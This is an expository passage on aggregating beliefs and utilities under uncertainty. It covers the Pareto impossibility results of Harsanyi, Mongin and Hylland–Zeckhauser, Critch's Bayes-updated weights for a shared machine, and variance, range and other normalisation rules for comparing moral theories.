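Harsanyi's theorem covers only groups whose members accept the same probabilities. But Ann and Bob may disagree about the chance of rain in Cardiff as well as about whether Cardiff is worth visiting. One person's candidate utility functions can also come with different factual beliefs, for instance if she learned each function from a different adviser. When beliefs differ, a group that satisfies Savage's axioms and adopts every preference its members all share usually has to ignore all but one of them.

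### A duel that both men want

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, illustrate the difficulty with two gentlemen who have agreed to fight a duel. Each assigns a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to not fighting, and −5 to losing and dying. Suppose each man is 90% sure that he will win.

| | First man wins | Second man wins | Expected utility of the duel |
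|---|---|---|---|
| First man | 1 | −5 | 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 |
| Second man | −5 | 1 | 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 |
| Group with equal weights | −4 | −4 | −4 on any beliefs |

Both men prefer the duel to backing down, as they would at any confidence of winning above 5/6, so a Pareto condition requires the group to prefer it too. But with equal weights, the group's utility is −4 whoever wins, so it prefers no duel, whatever it believes about their aim. Ceron and Vergopoulos (2017), in *Aggregation of Bayesian preferences*, describe the general conflict as one between Pareto dominance, which favours what every member prefers, and statewise dominance, which favours what is better in every state.

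Unequal weights help only if they are extreme. Suppose the group shares the first man's beliefs and gives his utility a weight of a and the second man's a weight of b. The duel is then worth 0.4a − 4.4b, so the group favours it only if a is more than 11 times b. If losing is worse, with a utility of −8.9, each man still expects 0.01 from the duel, but a must be more than 791 times b. As the utility of losing approaches −9, the required ratio grows without limit. So if a group with these beliefs endorses every duel both men want, it can't give the second man any weight.

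### Why one agent has to rule

Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs*, studied procedures that form the group's beliefs from the members' beliefs alone and its values from their values alone. They required the procedure to respect unanimous beliefs and to guarantee Pareto optimality, which means that the group never picks an option when every member prefers another. They proved that the group's beliefs must then always be those of one particular member.

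In *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, Mongin (1995) proved a similar result for a single fixed set of individual preferences. He assumed that the members and the group all satisfy Savage's axioms, but not that the group forms its beliefs and values separately. Mongin's *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* gives a sharper version for two agents, in a framework where acts can have lotteries as consequences. Suppose the agents' probabilities differ, and neither utility function is a rescaling of the other, even with the sign reversed. Under weak Pareto, the group must share both the probabilities and the preferences of one agent. Pareto indifference also allows the group to share one agent's probabilities and reverse all her preferences. The group can't satisfy strong Pareto, because it would have to take both agents' preferences into account.

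A short calculation shows why. Let P₁ and P₂ be the agents' probabilities and P₀ the group's. We choose an outcome z and set every utility function to 0 there.

1. As in Harsanyi's proof, Pareto indifference makes the group's expected utility a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities, with weights a₁ and a₂. Each agent's expected utility uses her own probabilities.
2. Apply this to an act that gives outcome x if event E occurs and z otherwise: P₀(E)u₀(x) = a₁P₁(E)u₁(x) + a₂P₂(E)u₂(x).
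3. If E is certain, this becomes u₀(x) = a₁u₁(x) + a₂u₂(x).
4. Substituting step 3 into step 2 gives a₁[P₁(E) − P₀(E)]u₁(x) + a₂[P₂(E) − P₀(E)]u₂(x) = 0.
5. This has to hold for every outcome x. If neither utility function is a multiple of the other, both coefficients must be 0. Any agent with a non-zero weight therefore has exactly the group's probabilities. If the agents disagree about even one event, only one of them can have any weight.

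Mongin (2015) points out in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* that a small disagreement is enough to produce unanimity like that of the duellists. Suppose Ann thinks the chance of rain is 30% and Bob thinks it is 20%. Consider the event that either it rains, or it stays dry and a pointer stops in a region with probability 0.3. Ann gives this event a probability of 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51, and Bob gives it 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44. If Ann prefers Cardiff and Bob prefers Amsterdam, both will want to go to Cardiff if the event occurs and to Amsterdam otherwise, rather than the other way round, because each thinks this plan is more likely to lead to their preferred city.

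The theorems have exceptions. If the members share their beliefs, Harsanyi's theorem applies. If they share a utility function, the group can adopt it and average their probabilities. Larger groups can also be exceptions when some members' beliefs or tastes are mixtures of other members'. For example, four people could hold the four possible pairings of a probability function, P or Q, with a utility function, u or v. If the group averages P and Q and adds u and v, its expected utility for every act is half the sum of the members' expected utilities. It therefore satisfies strong Pareto, although its members disagree about both facts and values.

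### Agreement in Bolker and Jeffrey's theory

One response to the duel is to apply the Pareto condition only to final outcomes. If everyone prefers one outcome to another, the group must too, but it can ignore preferences between prospects that depend on people's beliefs. Broome once defended this approach but came to think it faces a powerful objection. Savage's examples of consequences include a refreshing swim with friends, but a swimmer might get cramp and drown, so even a preference for the swim depends on beliefs about what will follow. Perhaps only a complete description of a possible world would count as a final outcome.

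In Bolker and Jeffrey's theory, we can always divide a proposition into more specific ones, so no outcomes are available to which we could restrict the Pareto condition. Broome proved that a group that satisfies the theory's axioms and strong Pareto must agree with all its members about every probability, given two further assumptions:

- For any prospect and any person, there is another prospect that is exactly as good or bad for that person and neutral for everyone else.
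- Everyone's utilities are unbounded, both above and below.

Broome finds the first assumption implausible. Almost everyone thinks a nuclear war would be terrible, but the assumption requires something just as bad for Ann that leaves everyone else indifferent. The second assumption is hard to assess. It fixes the probabilities, because in this theory the same preferences usually fit more than one probability function. Neither assumption is enough alone. Broome constructed a group that meets one of them and satisfies the axioms and strong Pareto, but whose probabilities still can't be made to agree with its members'.

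The conflict between the Pareto principle and disagreement about probabilities is therefore less general here than in Savage's theory. Broome suspects that the difference comes from the causally impossible gambles that Savage's theory adds.

### Applying Pareto only where the probabilities agree

Mongin calls agreement for conflicting reasons "spurious unanimity". In his example, a poor country with old traditions can have a bridge to a rich neighbour at no cost. Some of its people want the bridge because they expect it to end the old way of life. The others want it because they expect it to add a little convenience without changing the old way of life. Mongin argues that an observer needs reasons to endorse a preference, and that the people's reasons here conflict. The unanimous vote therefore doesn't settle whether the observer should support or oppose the bridge.

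Gilboa and colleagues therefore limit the Pareto condition to acts for which all members agree on the probability of each outcome. If every member is indifferent between two such acts, the group must be indifferent too. Brandl (2020) explains that these acts correspond to the lotteries in Harsanyi's theorem. Gilboa and colleagues prove that a group satisfies this limited condition if and only if its utility function is a constant plus a weighted sum of the members' utility functions, and its probability function is a weighted sum of their probability functions.

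The result about utility follows from Harsanyi's theorem. The result about beliefs is more surprising, because the condition says nothing about events on which the members disagree. The proof runs as follows:

1. Suppose everyone gives an event a probability of 1/2. Getting x if it occurs and y otherwise is then as good, for every member, as getting y if it occurs and x otherwise. The group must also be indifferent, even if it prefers x to y, so it gives the event 1/2 too.
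2. Suppose Ann thinks two events E and F equally likely, and so does Bob, though Ann's figure differs from his. In Savage's framework there is an event whose probability, for each member and for the group, is halfway between the probabilities of E and of not-F. Ann and Bob both give it 1/2, so by step 1 the group does as well. The group must therefore think E and F equally likely.
3. The group's probability for an event thus depends only on the members' probabilities for it. A similar mixing argument shows that the dependence is linear, with weights that add up to 1.

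The weights for beliefs needn't match the weights for utilities. A group could trust Ann's forecasts three times as much as Bob's and still give their tastes equal weight. Some weights can be negative unless we add stronger conditions, just as they can in Harsanyi's theorem when it assumes only Pareto indifference.

The restricted condition doesn't apply to the duel, because the men disagree about who will win. With equal weights, their averaged beliefs give each man an even chance, and the group prefers no duel. This approach therefore doesn't guarantee that the group will do what everyone wants. Gilboa and colleagues cite a similar case by Howard Raiffa, in which every expert on a panel prefers one option but their averaged beliefs and averaged utilities together favour another. Raiffa thought one should follow the averages.

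Averaging beliefs can go wrong even when the members of a group agree. In a version of Mongin's urn example, 10% of the balls are white. Ann and Bob each draw a ball, put it back and tell nobody its colour. Each then estimates the probability that the number of white balls drawn is even. Someone who drew white says 0.1, because the number is even only if the other ball is also white, and someone who drew black says 0.9. If both say 0.1, every average of their beliefs is also 0.1. But both must then have drawn white, so the number is certainly even.

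Ann and Bob report the same probability, so the restricted condition applies, and the group follows them in betting on an odd number and loses. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) raises this problem for the condition in general, and adds that an observer who knew the members' beliefs well enough to apply it could already pool their private information. Ann and Bob would change their minds if they heard each other's answers. The argument for averaging is therefore stronger when people have shared what they know and still disagree.

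Members may also be unable to give exact probabilities. A 2016 paper by Danan, Gajdos, Hill and Tallon lets each member have a set of plausible probability functions, and applies Pareto only to acts whose possible outcomes everyone ranks the same way. This excludes cases where members agree only because their conflicting tastes offset their conflicting beliefs. The group again adds up utilities, and each of its probability functions is a weighted sum of functions that its members find plausible. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) proposes a complementary condition, under which the group must have a belief that combines the members' beliefs, whichever plausible belief is taken from each member. Suppose one duellist puts his chance of winning between 85% and 95%, and his opponent puts that same chance between 5% and 15%. With equal weights, the group's range is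 45% to 55%.

### Keeping Pareto for whole plans

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, keeps the full Pareto condition and lets the weights change. He considers two players, such as two countries or a couple, who build a machine to act for both of them. They agree beforehand on a plan that specifies what the machine will do after every possible series of observations. Each player judges plans by her own beliefs and utility function. A plan is Pareto optimal if no other plan has a higher expected utility for both players. The rule for the weights follows in four steps:

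1. The machine can choose between plans at random before it observes anything, so the players' expected utilities mix as they do in Harsanyi's proof. A plan is then Pareto optimal exactly when it maximises w₁ · E₁[U₁] + w₂ · E₂[U₂] for some weights that are not negative and add up to 1. Here E₁ is an expectation by the first player's beliefs and E₂ by the second's.
2. We can split each expectation according to what the machine observes. For the first player, E₁[U₁] = Σ P₁(o) · E₁[U₁ | o], where the sum runs over the possible observations o.
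3. What the machine does after observing o affects only the terms for o. It must therefore choose whatever maximises w₁P₁(o) · E₁[U₁ | o] + w₂P₂(o) · E₂[U₂ | o].
4. Dividing both coefficients by their sum doesn't change the choice. The first player's new weight is

w₁′ = w₁P₁(o) / [w₁P₁(o) + w₂P₂(o)]

This has the form of Bayes's rule, with the old weight in place of a prior probability and P₁(o) as the likelihood. Each observation o multiplies the ratio of the first player's weight to the second's by P₁(o)/P₂(o). (When the machine's actions can affect what it observes, each player's probabilities take those actions as given.) If the players have the same beliefs, this factor is always 1 and the weights never change, as in Harsanyi's sum.

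In Critch's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. With equal starting weights, a red cake raises Alice's weight to 0.9. Giving her the whole cake then scores 27, while sharing it scores 20, so she gets it all. If the cake looks green, Bob gets it all. Beforehand, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 from this plan, but only 20 from always sharing. A robot with fixed weights can't match this, because it always shares the cake if the weights are equal, and any choice of fixed weights leaves at least one player expecting 20 or less.

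The same rule lets the duel go ahead, since each man expects 0.4 from it. But the result is now worth 0.4 instead of −4, whoever wins. If the first man wins, his weight rises to 0.9, and the result is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4. If the second man wins, the calculation is the same with the roles reversed.

Critch's machine avoids the impossibility theorems because it violates Savage's P3, preferring that Alice get the cake after a red signal and that Bob get it after a green one. Mongin had already shown that a group whose utilities may vary with the state can always add up its members' expected utilities. He objected that the group's preferences then no longer determine its probabilities. He tried to determine them using the hypothetical preferences of Karni, Schmeidler and Vind, and applied the Pareto condition to those preferences too. The group then had to adopt one member's beliefs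 wherever the members' tastes differed enough.

Relaxing the group's axioms in other ways may not help. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) allows the group more general preferences than expected utility theory does, so that the group can take account of its members' beliefs more flexibly. The paper gives a condition under which the group still can't satisfy Pareto without ignoring some members.

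A group that averages its members' beliefs also learns who forecasts well. When it observes a red cake and updates by Bayes's rule, it gives more weight to Alice's beliefs. But its weights on the members' utilities stay fixed, so it still shares the cake.

It may seem unfair that Alice gets the cake for predicting its colour, which has nothing to do with her claim to it. Critch replies that both players wanted this plan in advance. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, argue that trade based on different tastes is unobjectionable because tastes can't be wrong, whereas trade based on incompatible beliefs suggests that somebody is mistaken. They count a change as an improvement only if everyone would also want it under some single set of beliefs. The duel fails this test, and so does the cake plan, because Alice would prefer it to sharing only if the chance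 of red were above 2/3, and Bob only if it were below 1/3.

Critch assumes that the players know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Bob had seen the sensors tested, Alice would do better to ask him about the test than to bet against him. Critch's theorem also does not determine the starting weights. A plan that serves only Alice is Pareto optimal, although Bob would never agree to it. The players may also have an incentive to misreport their beliefs.

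### One person whose candidates come with factual beliefs

Critch's formula can naturally describe a single person whose candidate utility functions each come with their own factual beliefs. She treats each utility function and its beliefs as one hypothesis about how the world works and what is worth pursuing. If the candidates share a scale, the weights can be her credences, and she should update them by Bayes's rule because they are probabilities. The facts are then evidence about which utility function is right, so the value she expects an outcome to have can depend on them, and no single candidate has to determine her preferences.

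Whether she should bundle facts and values in this way depends on whether she thinks they are connected. Imagine that one inhabitant of Mongin's country is unsure whether modern life is better than the old way of life. She has heard only the two arguments for the bridge, and finds them equally convincing. Suppose its value is as follows:

| | Bridge transforms the country | Bridge changes little |
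|---|---|---|
| Modern life is better | 5 | 1 |
| The old way of life is better | −10 | 1 |

If she keeps each argument whole, she considers only two possibilities. Either modern life is better and the bridge will transform the country, or the old way is better and the bridge will change little. The bridge is worth 5 or 1, so its combined value is 3 and she supports it. But the effects of a bridge seem unrelated to which way of life is better. If she treats the two questions as independent, all four combinations are equally likely, and the combined value is −0.75. She then opposes the bridge, although both arguments she heard support it.

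The two approaches also respond differently to evidence. Suppose she learns that the bridge will certainly transform the country. If she kept each argument whole, she must conclude that modern life is better, and the bridge is now worth 5 to her. If she separated the arguments' beliefs from their utilities, she is as unsure about ways of life as before, and the bridge's value falls to −2.5. Her separate credences work like the group of four who held every combination of two beliefs and two tastes. She averages beliefs and utilities separately, and she follows any ranking that all four combinations support, but not always one that both original arguments support.

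Facts and values are sometimes connected. An adviser who forecasts accurately may have good judgment in general, which would be a reason to trust her more about values too. Critch notes that many philosophers consider it a mistake to mix "is" and "ought", but that many people feel they can answer moral questions by observing the world. Someone who used his rule to update pairs of beliefs and utility functions might feel this way.

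The connection is clearest when the candidates describe another person's tastes. Clara's credence that her father had Ann's tastes fell from 0.8 to 0.5 when she found the postcards, so he was four times as likely to leave such postcards if he had Bob's tastes than if he had Ann's. If she had chosen a Pareto-optimal plan for both possibilities beforehand, the ratio of her weights would have had to shift by the same factor of four. This requirement excludes two rules that Harsanyi's theorem allowed: squaring the credences, which changes the ratio by a factor of 16, and equal weights, which leave it unchanged. It allows weighting by credence, even on a scale where Ann's tastes count four times as much, because a fixed multiplier doesn't affect the factor by which the ratio changes.

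## Setting the scale by a rule

Clara's updating leaves the multipliers unchanged, so no postcard can correct a wrong one. Some authors therefore set the multipliers by a rule that applies to each utility function separately and needs no preferences between mixed prospects. The rule normalises each function by dividing it by a measure of how widely its values are spread.

### Three rules and one donor

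Suppose the donor has a credence of 2/3 in the welfare theory and 1/3 in the beauty theory, and has four options.

| | Welfare theory | Beauty theory |
|---|---|---|
| Large hospital | 10 | 0 |
| Hospital with a garden | 8 | 4 |
| Clinic in a park | 6 | 7 |
| Keep the money | 0 | 0 |

Three measures of spread give three rules:

- Range: the highest value minus the lowest. This is 10 on the welfare theory and 7 on the beauty theory.
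- Maximum minus mean: the highest value minus the average. The averages are 6 and 2.75, so the differences are 4 and 4.25.
- Variance: the average squared distance from the mean, which is 14 on the welfare theory and about 8.69 on the beauty theory. To make the variances equal, we divide each function by the square root of its variance, called the standard deviation. The standard deviations are about 3.74 and 2.95.

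Dividing by these numbers and weighting by the credences gives the following combined values. Keeping the money always scores 0.

| Rule | Large hospital | Hospital with a garden | Clinic in a park |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 0.67 | 0.72 | **0.73** |
| Maximum minus mean | **1.67** | 1.65 | 1.55 |
| Variance | 1.78 | **1.88** | 1.86 |

Each rule leads to a different choice. One unit on the beauty theory counts as much as 1.43 units on the welfare theory under the range rule, 0.94 units under the maximum-minus-mean rule, and 1.27 units under the variance rule.

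Ted Lockhart proposed the range rule for moral theories, and economists call it the zero-one rule. Boutilier's convention is the special case in which all the functions share their best and worst outcomes. Andrew Sepielli mentioned equalising the maximum minus the mean only to argue that the range rule was arbitrary, since one could just as well equalise something other than the range.

### The case for equal variance

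Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord reply to Sepielli in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. They judge rules by a principle of equal say, on which theories with equal credence should have equal influence over the agent's decisions. They are motivated by the worry that a careless choice of scale can let one theory determine almost every decision. For example, average utilitarianism values the average welfare of a population, and total utilitarianism values the sum. If we scale the two theories to agree about worlds with one person, the total view will determine almost every real decision about population, even at a low credence, because real worlds contain billions of people. If we scale them to agree about worlds with 10¹⁰⁰ people, the average view will determine those decisions instead.

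Maximum minus mean fails this test because it can treat a theory and its reverse differently. If nine of ten options score 10 and one scores 0, the measure is 1. If the scores are reversed, so that nine options score 0 and one scores 10, the measure is 9. The first theory would then have nine times the influence of the second.

The range rule favours theories that sort options into two groups. In the paper's example, Sophie has a credence of 1% in a theory that forbids all lying and 99% in a utilitarian theory whose values range from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. The range rule makes a lie as bad on the first theory as going from the best to the worst of these outcomes is on the second. Under this rule, Sophie therefore mustn't lie to a murderer to save her family, even if her credence in the first theory falls to 0.000001%.

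Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give two formal arguments for variance. The first treats a theory's scores for n options as a point in n-dimensional space. A theory on which all options are equally good has no influence, so we can measure a theory's influence by its distance from the nearest point where all scores are equal. We reach that point by replacing every score with the mean, so the distance is the standard deviation times √n. Since √n is the same for every theory, equal distances require equal variances. This result depends on using straight-line distance. If we instead measure distance by the largest change in any one score, we get the range rule, and if we add up the changes, we get a rule based on the average distance from the median. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues grant that straight-line distance isn't obviously the right choice.

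The second argument borrows the idea of voting power, which is the chance that one more vote changes an election:

1. The agent's other credences already give every option some overall score, which we treat as random. We now add a tiny credence p in a theory T.
2. This reverses the ranking of two options only if their scores were nearly tied. The probability is proportional to p times the gap between the options on T.
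3. A reversal gains T an amount equal to that gap. The expected gain is therefore proportional to the gap squared.
4. Averaged over randomly chosen pairs of options, the squared gap is twice the variance. An extra sliver of credence is therefore worth the same to every theory exactly when all the variances are equal.

Someone who cares only about the chance of changing the decision can stop at step 2, which supports equalising the average gap instead. The full theorem needs several assumptions:

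- The random scores have a smooth distribution, with some probability density almost everywhere.
- Relabelling the options doesn't change that distribution.
- Whether one option is available doesn't depend on which others are.
- A technical bound keeps the effect of a small credence finite when we average it over all decision situations.

The relabelling assumption is the hardest to accept. Almost every moral theory ranks murder far below paying a tax, so those two options are never nearly tied, and a theory gains no influence from a large gap between them. But the gap still adds to the theory's variance, which shrinks its unit, so a theory that condemns murder very strongly would lose influence over disputes about tax. The theorem also measures each theory's gain in the units the rule assigns, so it cannot independently confirm that those units are comparable.

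### Armstrong's axioms and the symmetric case

Stuart Armstrong worked on these rules with the same three authors, but he ended up less sure which is best. He set out axioms for any method of combining utility functions, and all three rules satisfy the first four:

- Relevant data: two utility functions that agree about every available strategy are interchangeable.
- Continuity: the combined utility function changes continuously with the credences.
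- Individual normalisation: we scale each function without regard to the others, then add them with the credences as weights.
- Symmetry: relabelling the strategies makes no difference.

Further conditions separate the rules.

| Condition | Range | Maximum minus mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing a theory's preferences doesn't change its unit | yes | no | yes |
| Listing an option twice makes no difference | yes | no | no |
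| Splitting a situation by an irrelevant detail makes no difference | yes | yes | no |

The donor's choice shows why the second condition matters. If she lists "keep the money in one bank" and "keep the money in another" as separate options, the top choice under the variance rule changes from the hospital with a garden to the clinic in a park, which scores 1.79 to the hospital's 1.76. Under the maximum-minus-mean rule, it changes from the large hospital to the hospital with a garden. She can avoid these changes by weighting the options and splitting one weight between the duplicates, but then she has to justify the weights.

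For the third condition, suppose the donor is equally likely to face a decision about a hospital, which matters only on the welfare theory, or one about a landscape, which matters only on the beauty theory. Getting either decision right is worth 1. Over her four possible plans, each theory's variance is 1/16. Now suppose that before any landscape decision she will see a star that is equally likely to look red or blue, and that its colour matters on neither theory. Her plans can depend on the colour, so some of them protect the landscape only half the time. The variance on the beauty theory falls to 1/32, so the rule multiplies that theory's utilities by an extra √2.

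Armstrong's summary of the joint work, *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, calls this failure "a big worry". The failure depends on computing the variance over whole plans. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer a version that computes the variance within each decision situation and then averages these variances. Splitting one situation into two identical ones leaves that average unchanged. Armstrong notes that the range rule has the best formal properties, but doubts that the worst possible result should affect the scale. He finds maximum minus mean most appealing because it measures the improvement from acting at random to acting as well as possible.

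The scale seems beyond dispute when two equally likely utility functions differ only by a swap of outcomes. *A permutation argument for comparing utility functions* (Armstrong, 2017) begins with such a case. Suppose tea, coffee and water score 3, 1 and 0 on the first function and 1, 3 and 0 on the second, so that swapping tea and coffee turns each function into the other. Since nothing distinguishes the two functions, the agent should simply add them.

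Armstrong extends this to unequal credences, and to functions that assign the same values in a different order. Suppose the second function now gives tea, coffee and water the values 0, 3 and 1. Imagine an agent who knows that three boxes are worth 3, 1 and 0, but not which drink is in which box. Her uncertainty now looks factual, so she should weight the two functions by her credences. Cotton-Barratt suspected that this argument concluded more than its assumptions justified, and that matching drinks to boxes differently would change the recommendation. Armstrong replied that every matching gives the same one.

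That reply is correct, but the argument assumes that the scale is the same whichever function is right. The boxes are always taken to be worth 3, 1 and 0, and not, say, twice as much if the second function is right. The argument therefore applies only if the pattern of values is all that matters.

This is a strong restriction. When there are only two options, any two theories that disagree become mirror images after rescaling. Someone evenly divided about whether a human life is worth one chicken's life or a million would then have to be indifferent between saving one human and saving two chickens, and also between saving one human and saving half a million chickens. Symmetry also doesn't favour one rule over another, since all the rules agree when the patterns match.

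### Options that nobody chooses

If the agent sets the scale once, on a fixed list of outcomes, the multipliers are constants. Her combined value is then the expectation of a single utility function, Σ pᵢkᵢuᵢ, so it satisfies all four vNM axioms. It also satisfies the Pareto condition, because the multipliers are positive.

This fails if she sets the scale using only the options that happen to be available. Suppose her credences in the two theories are 0.6 and 0.4, and option A scores 1 and 0 on them, while B scores 0 and 1. Both ranges are 1, so A beats B by 0.6 to 0.4. Adding an option C that scores −9 and 0 raises the range on the first theory to 10, which shrinks A's weighted advantage over B on that theory from 0.6 to 0.06. B's advantage on the second theory is still 0.4, so she picks B. C reverses her choice even though it is worse than A on the first theory and no better on the second.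 Any score for C below −0.5 on the first theory would do the same. She would also pick A without C and B with it if she set the scale by variance or by maximum minus mean.

Her ranking within either set of options can still satisfy the vNM axioms, as long as she holds the scale fixed while comparing lotteries over that set. But the theorem concerns a single ranking of all lotteries, so whether A is at least as good as B can't depend on which other options are available. The reversal violates a condition usually called independence of irrelevant alternatives, which differs from the vNM independence axiom.

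Trying to build one ranking out of her choices between pairs can also produce a cycle. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove this with three theories.

| Option | First theory (0.4) | Second theory (0.3) | Third theory (0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 0 |

With only two options, every such rule makes the difference in utility between them the same size on every theory, so the option favored by theories with more total credence wins. B beats A by 0.7 to 0.3, C beats B by 0.7 to 0.3, and A beats C by 0.6 to 0.4, which violates transitivity.

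They therefore prefer to set the scale across all the decision situations the agent might face, weighted by her fundamental prior, the credences she had before any evidence. The scale then stays the same as she learns. But she will rarely know where her present options lie in such a vast distribution. They accept this disadvantage because they want a standard for correct decisions, not a procedure for making them.

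Fixing the list makes the agent consistent but doesn't determine what should be on it. If two people have the credences above but only one includes C, one will always prefer A to B and the other will always prefer B to A, yet both will satisfy the axioms. Chajewska's convention of including death changed the traveller's booking in the same way.

One reader of *Intertheoretic utility comparison* suggested giving an extra dollar the same value on every theory to avoid far-fetched outcomes. But a theory on which dollars hardly matter would then get an enormous multiplier. The reader also noticed a problem with diminishing returns. If value is the logarithm of the money spent on a cause, an extra dollar is worth ten times as much when $10 has been spent as when $100 has. Cutting the budget from $100 to $10 would therefore divide the theory's multiplier by ten, and so justify further cuts until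 nothing was left.

### Whether equal say is the right aim

Giving a theory little influence doesn't wrong it, because a theory isn't a person. If little is at stake according to a theory, the agent's scale should arguably reflect that. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues raise this objection themselves, and disagree with one another about whether equal say is relevant to how theories really compare. They suggest that equal say could still supply a scale where no true comparison exists, or replace the true comparison when that comparison would give one theory too much power.

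The second use would help with a theory on which lying is wrong unless it does as much good as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. If saving a life has the same value on this theory as on utilitarianism, a 0.0001% credence in the theory is enough to rule out nearly every lie. Equalising the variances prevents this.

But the same rule discards differences in stakes that seem clear. Two theories might assign the same value to human welfare, while only the second assigns value to animal welfare. If the animal part varies independently of the human part and has three times the variance, the second theory has four times the variance of the first. The rule then halves the second theory's unit. Saving a human life therefore counts for half as much if animals matter as it does if they don't, which hardly anyone who is unsure about animals would accept.

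The natural remedy is to hold the value of human welfare fixed. Christian Tarsney defends comparisons of this kind, but only within classes of theories that share suitable principles. The donor's two theories have no value in common, so Tarsney's method doesn't apply to them, and giving them equal say is more attractive. Even then, equal say serves as a convention for reaching a decision. On Riedener's definition, an agent who ranked all mixed prospects by the equal-say rule would make the rule's comparisons true, so she couldn't also treat the rule as overriding them.

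### Credences about the correct utility function

Jennifer Carr proposed in 2020 that we can avoid comparing theories by not assigning a utility function to each one. The agent instead forms credences about "the correct utility function, whichever it is", much as we can estimate the height of the tallest person in a building without knowing who that is. Writing u* for the correct function, the value of an option a is

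V(a) = Σ P(u*(a) = λ) · λ

where the sum runs over the possible values λ. Carr, in *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons*, explains that the agent defines these values in relation to one another. She might divide her credence between an act's being acceptable but nothing to applaud, being wrong but not evil, and being monstrous. The numbers state which possibility she has in mind, so she doesn't have to discover how they compare.

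Height has a unit independent of the people we measure. Aboodi (2022) argues in *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparison* that Carr's agent still needs such a unit. He imagines Extani*, who wonders whether he may eat fish and trusts two philosophers, Peter Singer and W. D. Ross. Each has recommended maximising the expected value of a particular function. Extani* can ignore theories and divide his credence between the two functions, but he has no reason to think that they share a unit.

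The proposal does work for Aboodi's other character, Inti, whose uncertainty comes from her own conflicting intuitions. If animal suffering is negligible, she assigns 1 to eating the fish, −1 to avoiding it, and 0 to a neutral act such as leaning slightly to the left. If animal suffering counts as much as human suffering, she still assigns −1 to avoiding the fish, because missing a meal she craves is just as frustrating, but she assigns −6 to eating it. With equal credences, eating averages −2.5 and avoiding averages −1, so she avoids the fish. Normalising the two hypotheses on these two options would have produced a tie.

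Aboodi thinks that Inti's comparison is justified because she built both hypotheses on one unit and her evidence supports holding the frustration fixed. He adds that she could just as well call the hypotheses theories. This seems right, so Carr's proposal helps an agent who already has a scale but doesn't give Extani* one. Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, likewise appeals to what the agent desires on the supposition that a moral theory is true. If she can compare the strength of such desires across theories, she is answering Houlding's questions about pairs.

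### Theories without exact values

Carr calls the missing common scale the easy problem, and sees reasonable prospects of solving it. Her hard problem concerns theories that only rank options, or that leave some comparisons open. She doubts that a theory that only ranks options could be credible. Such a theory would rank giving $5,000 to a malaria charity above giving $4,999, and both above bombing a school, but the bombing wouldn't count as much worse than the smaller gift. She takes theories with partly indeterminate values more seriously, and represents each by a set of utility functions, which we can call its readings.

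The difficulty is how to combine the readings of different theories. In a version of her example, the agent has equal credence in two theories, each with two readings.

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| First theory, reading x | 5 | 1 |
| First theory, reading y | 0 | 2 |
| Second theory, reading x | 4 | 1 |
| Second theory, reading y | 0 | 2 |

A common rule permits any option that is best on at least one way of making the values exact. If we pair x with x and y with y, A averages 4.5 or 0 and B averages 1 or 2, so the agent may choose either. If we pair each x with the other theory's y, A averages 2.5 or 2 and B averages 1.5 both times, so she must choose A. Nothing in the theories seems to determine which pairing to use, even if we know how their units compare. Equalising the variance of every reading wouldn't help either, because it changes the readings' scales without pairing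 them.

Carr considers three responses. One is to use only each theory's highest and lowest value for an option. But suppose someone is torn between a Taiwanese restaurant, worth 3 on one reading and 1 on the other, and an Indian restaurant, worth 1 and 3 respectively. The restaurants have the same highest and lowest values, so under this rule a $1 discount at the Taiwanese restaurant would make it better than the Indian one, even though she should be as torn as before.

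Another response allows every pairing, but this goes wrong when theories overlap. Suppose self-realisation contributes between 1 and 4 units to an outcome's value on both theories, and happiness contributes 1 more unit on the second. The outcome is then worth more on the second theory whatever the value of self-realisation, yet one pairing gives it 4 on the first theory and 2 on the second. Extra pairings can also change what the agent may do, because an option is permitted if it comes out best on even one pairing.

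Carr favours a response that allows only some pairings, and she adapts her earlier proposal to it. Each hypothesis about the correct values becomes an ordered list of utility functions, and the agent averages the first entries, then the second entries, and so on. The agent decides what the order means when she describes her hypotheses, as Inti did with her unit. If a theory only ranks options, the set of readings includes every utility function that ranks them the same way. Carr accepts that the agent may then choose almost any option that isn't dominated by another.
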